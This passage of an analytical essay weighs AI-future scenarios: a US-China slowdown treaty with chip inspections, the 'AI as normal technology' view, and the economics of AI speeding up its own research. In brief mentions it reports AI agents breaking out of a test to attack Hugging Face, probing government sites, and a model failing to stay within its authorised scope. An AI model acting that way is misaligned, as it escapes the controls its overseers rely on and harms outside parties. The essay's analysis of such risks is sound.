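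Spreading AI among companies also does not make citizens useful to the state. With 8 percent of people working, the government would depend on AI for its revenue, as Drago and Laine fear. The dividend would survive only if voters had secured it before they lost their economic leverage. The team hopes honest AI advisers would help voters see this in time.

### Could a country cheat?

The missing 1.5 percent of chips would be enough for a secret project. Alexander says the team expects such a project to need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project puts the secret project's chance of winning below 10 percent and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That figure would reassure me less if winning meant permanent control of the world, since some governments have accepted worse odds for smaller gains.

 

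A reader objects that China could gain by slowing America down, even if its own secret project failed. But if China wanted the slowdown for its own sake, it would also want the deal to last, so it would have a reason not to risk the deal by cheating.

A more serious objection to the plan, raised by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, is that somebody will probably discover a much more efficient way to train AI. Superhuman AI might then run on ordinary computers, and counting chips would be useless. The commenter would forbid researchers to publish such discoveries, as governments did with radar and nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied in the discussion that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but said it was open to stricter rules if there was political support for them. Another commenter pointed out that if only the two governments knew of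 such a discovery, each could use it without the other finding out.

The plan is meant to slow the improvement of algorithms while letting computing power grow, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. This creates a different danger, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, both countries could use ten years' worth of new chips in a race even faster than the one they had avoided.

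The team's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country might hold a switch that turns off the other's data centres, or build its own in a third country (America's in Mongolia, China's in Canada), where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The threat to destroy them would become less believable as the plan succeeded, because by 2036 they would be doing most of the world's work and losing them would ruin both economies. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting computing power directly would deal with Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce.

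### What delay costs

A ten-year delay means that some people die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Alexander replies that the slow path is still very fast, with a cure for cancer by 2035. He also accepts that waiting has dangers, which he gives as reasons not to wait fifty years. Arms treaties break down. New START, the last limit on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university train a dangerous AI, and no inspector could watch every university. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen in any year.

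He is less convincing about what happens if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. He writes that in that case he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. But the world would have delayed useful inventions and built an intrusive inspection system to prevent something that was never going to happen.

### Whether the handover leaves people in charge

Plan A ends in about 2040, when people are very sure that AI is aligned and give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but if one of them attempted a coup, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse to help. Alexander argues that people would by then be the main remaining danger.

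Handing over control may be wise, but it is also a form of replacement, since people would be giving up control on purpose. Elected leaders could decide almost anything except whether to take the missiles back. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an outside review, notes that the scenario's tone suggests the handover will go well but that its authors avoid calling it wise. Critics also doubt that the AIs would be good enough at philosophy to be trusted with such decisions. In an Alignment Forum reply about *AI 2040*, one of its authors agreed that this was a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

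The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even then. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that something like Plan A happens and avoids total catastrophe.

### Is anyone slowing down?

Events in 2026 give some idea of whether companies and governments would accept such limits. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after further incidents and said it would resume only when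 it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

That month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals depend on competitors and governments.

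The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Neither measure limits what either country may build, but a treaty like Plan A's would have to start with talks like these.

There is at least as much evidence on the other side. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The same reasoning keeps the race going in *AI 2027*. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce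 it. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

The pauses show that companies will accept some commercial loss after a bad enough scare. But each company was reacting to problems with its own systems and decided for itself when to start again. The pauses don't seem to have slowed the field much, given the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October. Plan A would also need much more openness than Anthropic showed in redacting parts of METR's report.

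Timing may be the plan's biggest problem. *Additional research for Plan A* says the plan probably won't happen, because it needs the US government to change course. Political support should grow as AI disrupts more of people's lives, but secret projects would be much harder to contain if a deal started in the middle of an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, a president acts in 2028 or 2029, but Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher before then unless companies slow down. Kokotajlo has come to think that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress relies heavily on American research, so this would slow both countries without waiting for a treaty.

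### What has to go right

The British government's Augmented Growth scenario is less demanding than either route, because its AI is still well short of superintelligence in 2030. The two routes need the following to reach superintelligence and keep people in charge.

| Assumption | Slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| People can control expert-level AI while it helps to align its successors | For about six months | For about five years, or longer if necessary |
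| The race stops in time | American companies merge, but China keeps racing until after superintelligence arrives | America and China agree before an intelligence explosion |
| Neither country can cheat successfully | New chips run only AI that obeys the treaty | Inspectors find nearly all chips, and secret projects are too slow |
| Those who control AI don't abuse it | Up to twenty people restrain themselves | Public research and competition restrain companies, and later AI restrains governments |
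| People without jobs still get a share | The government pays a basic income | Voters secure a dividend while they still have influence |

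## The view that replacement is not close

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society slowly even without a treaty, chip inspections and a decade of restraint, which Plan A says are needed to slow it down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it, as they have of earlier inventions, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Narayanan told Persuasion that he disagrees with the many claims that the transformation will happen within a year or two.

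### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to a changed society into four stages. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and hardware is limited |
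| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable, and much of what workers know is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People take time to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The second limit is why AI learned chess so much faster than driving. AlphaZero became better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developers had to keep each round small enough to be safe, so the process took over two decades.

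Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help it spot cases the doctor has missed.

The third limit is easy to overlook because people can try a new chatbot the day it comes out. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

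For the last limit, they rely on the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. *AI's three stage revolution* explains that owners at first kept the shafts and belts that had carried power from the steam engine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order materials moved through the factory. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom.

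### Why they talk about power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI. They expect few real tasks in which machines greatly outperform such people.

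Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They propose using established engineering methods to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of such supervision. They think the market will encourage it, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

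Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a person paired with a chess computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If running a company became like that, competition would push firms to drop human supervision, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to hand over control.

### LeCun and Marcus doubt the technology itself

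This argument does not depend on AI research slowing down. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue separately that companies are building the wrong kind of system.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks a system must learn how the physical world behaves so that it can predict what its actions will do, and that text is a poor source for this. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun has since founded a company to build the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

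He has also argued that small chances of error add up, because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going irretrievably wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a model would complete a thousand-step task 37 percent of the time and a five-thousand-step task less than 1 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that models can't notice and repair their mistakes, but they have become much better at doing so. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. For GPT-4 in 2023, that length was about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, since METR's tasks are done on a computer.

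Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learned from. He proposes combining them with older kinds of software that follow explicit rules. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Today's leading systems write and run ordinary programs, and some check their proofs with software. If that counts as the combination Marcus wanted, he was right about what was missing, but the gap is no longer a reason to think replacement is far off.

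### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If it kept rising by the same amount each month, half of American firms would use AI in about five years. Counting firms would overstate AI's importance in that a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts as a user, but it could also understate it, because most firms are small and a few large ones employ many people.

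McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Managers reported these results themselves to a firm that sells advice about AI, which makes the unchanged profit figure more convincing than the rise in use.

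If AI has large effects anywhere, they should show up in programming. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked software development from writing code to publishing it. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). One would expect this if people still had to decide what to build, test it and find users. It also fits Naam's argument that AI does less on messy work than its test scores suggest.

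The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. Their original 2025 study used payroll records and compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of a whole firm doing badly. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could have hurt junior programmers more than other staff in the same firm. AI probably explains part of the gap, but it is difficult to say how much.

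### The reply from the AI 2027 team

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. While hospitals hesitated, doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

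Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology by citing a survey by the American Medical Association. It found that most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before. The surveys asked different questions, and neither figure measures how much doctors relied on the answers.

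A stronger part of the reply is that AI Futures Project's scenario doesn't need most of the economy to adopt AI. It depends on AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models as soon as the models work. So the Census figures are good evidence against gradual replacement in the next few years, but very little evidence about a rapid takeover.

Alexander's team also questions whether there is a speed limit on learning. A teenager can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive need not take decades, and a future AI might learn as much from each hour as the teenager does. That may be right, although the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. The team also expects superintelligence to help remove the obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan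 and Kapoor respond that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the high costs of this are well known.

### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the near future and found none. Their joint statement, published in *Asterisk* that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement.

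The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and cheaper. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They thought this would probably not happen before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. None of them would have been very surprised if AI in late 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris.

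They also agree on policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give current ones autonomous control of critical systems. Companies should publish safety information, outside auditors should test their models, and governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

The remaining disputes are about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because such a system would have to learn from the real world at the pace real events unfold. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 considers it more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research within a decade, and predicts that progress will then speed up dramatically. It also predicts that external controls will fail against superhuman systems, so it treats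 alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it merely helpful.

### What has changed since

Some of these expectations already look too cautious. The teams thought models might match the best humans on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by 2027 or 2028. The best model scored under 1 percent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The teams also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warns that some results could contain errors. Other sciences may take longer because, unlike mathematics, they can require laboratory work or clinical trials.

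Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly contradict the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had already made about an earlier experiment. But the result does make it harder to believe that human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone or anything can be.

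Their confidence about control has held up less well. They wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

Their claim that test scores exaggerate usefulness still holds, and the figures on software releases support it. Their claim that unreliability delays products also holds. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But the company still had the model, and delaying its release protects people only from dangers that arise from customers' use of it.

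### A future between the two

AI could also transform daily life without ever becoming superintelligent. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), written in response to a request for alternatives to *AI 2027*, describes such a future. In it, AI becomes reliable and able to work for long periods but stops improving at solving new and difficult problems. By spring 2027, about 4 percent of people are still smarter than the best models. Most jobs don't need those people, so AI takes over a great deal of office work, but there is no intelligence explosion because AI research still needs them.

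The harm in this scenario is social. By summer 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring for office jobs, and young people spend their days with AI friends and endless made-to-order videos. No machine seizes power, but many people have little to do and no human company.

Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected to get details wrong, and so far they seem to have underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would grow and overestimated how fast the economic effects would follow. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this pattern. Judging by what METR found at Anthropic, AI already contributes more to AI research than the scenario allowed for in 2027. The scenario also projected that hiring for office work would be down by over two-thirds in autumn 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, although a fall in hiring takes time to show up in employment.

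### What this branch needs

One reason replacement could be far off is technical. Present methods may stall before AI can do open-ended research, and researchers may not find better ones soon. LeCun is trying to find them, and his success would bring replacement closer.

The economic reason needs more assumptions, because it allows AI to keep improving. Developers would have to keep testing AI for important work in the real world, at a pace that people and regulators set, and cautious organisations would have to survive competition with bold ones. It would also have to be true that no AI company, government or army could gain a decisive advantage from AI while everyone else was still adapting, and that ordinary engineering controls would hold even if alignment remained unsolved. People would have to use the extra time, since a delay alone may only postpone the problem. A blogger who doubts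 *AI 2027* makes this last point in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) by asking whether adding 20 years to the story would make anyone feel much better.

This view depends most on the assumption that capable AI will not remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't help redesign factories, train workers or lobby for changes in the law, but AI already can. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies built around AI instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

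## Whether AI research will speed itself up

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both accept that AI already helps people build better AI, but they disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next one. If that help falls even slightly short of what is needed to keep up the pace, a burst of progress would slow down on its own.

### The arithmetic of the loop

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who devised it in 1995 to describe research in general. For AI, let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much capability a company gets out of a given amount of computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of A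 is then proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is normally no more than 1. If it is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, R grows with A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. The table below uses invented values, with λ at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months.

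| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% | 3.7 years | All further doublings fit within about 7.5 years of the start |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.6 | 107% | 7 years | Growth keeps slowing |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. No real software will become infinitely good, so something outside the equation has to stop the process first. The rows are hard to tell apart early on because nobody can measure software quality precisely enough. After one year, the software would be 4.2 times as good as at the start in the top row and 3.8 times as good in the bottom row.

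### The time each round takes

The equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build another. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that researchers have neglected it. If every round takes at least a month, a year can include at most twelve rounds. Progress might still be extremely fast, but it could never shoot up towards infinity as in the top row, because that would require the length of a round to shrink towards zero.

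Some rounds of self-improvement are already short, because an AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds. But those tools contribute only a small part of its research ability, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over research from people, then hold steady at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

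A speedup without runaway acceleration would still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Much of the *AI 2027* scenario could happen at that speed.

### Chips, experiments and data

An AI that does research needs chips both to run on and to test its ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and the rest for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for chips. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, though, and might learn more from small ones. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their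 results were inconclusive.

The loop could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit. It could make the first week of the harvest much faster without shortening the last one.

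More chips would help, and more capable AI earns money to buy them. But data centres take years to build, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects. Some algorithms are also useful mainly in very large training runs, so a company might invent a better one and lack the chips to benefit from it.

Tom Reed raises a different problem in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay from May 2026. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. He thinks simulations wouldn't fix this, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand. If he is right, automating AI research might produce a system that is superhuman at mathematics and code but mediocre at much else. A laboratory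 that had automated only its own research would then be unlikely to produce a system like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which has mastered office politics.

Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow acceleration might broaden, because a system that was excellent only at improving algorithms could discover one that learns from very few examples. The system would then need much less practice at everything else.

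### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

Most attempts to date the loop start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

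Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Automating AI Research* that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which take a person a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so such jobs are now well within reach.

The measure has since reached the limit of METR's present tasks. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring 2026. Replacing them will be slow and expensive, because someone has to complete each new task to establish how long it takes, which could mean a month of work for a single task.

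Ord doubts that METR's time horizon could reveal an intelligence explosion, even with better tasks. An infinite horizon would only mean that a model never failed at the kind of work METR tests. Such a model might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and it wouldn't necessarily complete each round of the loop any faster.

### Models that give dates

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of takeoff in 2023, for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measures progress in "effective" computing power, which counts better software as if it were more chips. The user enters how much effective computing power it would take to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less would be enough for one that can do a fifth of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on both chips and software, which makes it possible to automate the remaining tasks.

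The main output of Davidson's model is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years, according to a reader's summary in the LessWrong discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*. A government could do very little in ten months but might write and enforce several laws in twelve years, so the model is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for planning.

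*AI 2027* uses its own models. One extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI qualifies as a "superhuman coder", which happens in March 2027 in the scenario. For each later step, *AI 2027* estimates how long human researchers would take and divides that time by the speed-up it expects from AI.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is the best-known technical criticism. The AI 2027 team gave substantial weight to a version of the trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. By the same arithmetic as in the top row of the table, all the doublings then fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes four and a half months, AI will be able to do tasks of any length in under four years. This holds whether today's models can manage tasks of fifteen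 minutes or of a fraction of a second, so the present state of the technology hardly affects the forecast. Titotal also thought the team had little evidence for choosing this curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found a few real mistakes, promised to fix them, and paid a $500 bounty. But they stood by the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They expected the curve to bend upwards because an AI that matched people at everything could handle a task of any length, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than any steady exponential. It also seems easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. These are fair arguments for a bend, but the date when superhuman coders arrive depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is, and the arguments don't establish either.

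The team published a new model in December 2025. It first estimates when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole programming staff, then how fast AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. An explosion follows if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is the same comparison as between λ and β. The new model's date for full automation of coding is several years later than the old one's, mostly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

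The forecasts then moved earlier again. In its first update of 2026, AI Futures Project reported that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had required an automated coder to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, but after seeing Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one-year tasks. That brings the date forward by about six months if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to arrive during 2027.

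If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in about July 2028. Even then, a model would complete tasks of that length only half the time. A date in 2027 therefore requires either a faster trend or an automated researcher that doesn't need to complete such long tasks. The team has moved its dates later and then earlier within about a year, which suggests that its models reflect its judgement more than they constrain it.

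### What AI does inside the companies

In August 2026, AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to Anthropic figures reported in a summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, a research centre. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

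Neither figure measures the speed of research, since a company could have AI write all its code and still wait just as long for its experiments. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR's October assessment found roughly a doubling, but only on well-specified tasks.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. They still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

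The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing on AI agents in February and about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted on his blog. Most of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows how much researchers use the agents and that they find them worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research. OpenAI's own data on the speed of its progress showed only a small increase.

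Tests outside the companies have produced less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of research beyond engineering, which an automated researcher would need most.

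METR tried a task with a clearer score, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The speedrun is a hard test because people had already made most of the easy improvements, but experts have worked even more on frontier companies' own training methods.

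If AI were already speeding up its own development in a runaway loop, models should be improving at an accelerating rate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose only slightly faster, at about 16 points a year. It is possible, though, that AI's help has grown a great deal and that progress would have slowed without it.

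### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, a team of nine economists, used this index to estimate the strength of the loop in September 2026. Software efficiency and the effort companies put into research have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency, and that λ and β are about equal. They estimate that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must then roughly double research effort again, which works out to about 15 percent more effort for each point.

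The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A little over a year earlier, when Claude Code came out, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. The score rose by about 16 points over that period, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a model that scored 4.5 points higher would increase research effort by about half, and each round of the loop would be weaker than the last.

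The margin is less secure than it looks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when one counts every stage of development. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their own productivity, and a faster engineer does not speed up the experiments. They do, however, expect each point to become more valuable, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

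Naam's doubts about test scores apply here too. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If they stay flat, better models will add little to research effort, however high they score on tests.

More than 20 researchers, among them Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark of Anthropic, take the other view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They argue that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this extra labor could overcome both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the tasks that are hard to automate. Clark and Pachocki work for companies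 that benefit if investors believe this, though they signed in a personal capacity and the paper asks governments to constrain their employers.

These two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham's team measured the loop while people still did most of the research, whereas the group around Hinton asks what happens once they don't. Human researchers may be the bottleneck that keeps the value of each point down. Removing the last of them could suddenly strengthen the loop, or it could show that chips were the real limit. In a note on the results, METR (2026) researchers Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, write that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The best available estimate is that the loop could not sustain itself in mid-2026, but this estimate is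 rough, and a plausible change in one input would reverse it. The loop is also getting stronger.

### What would settle it

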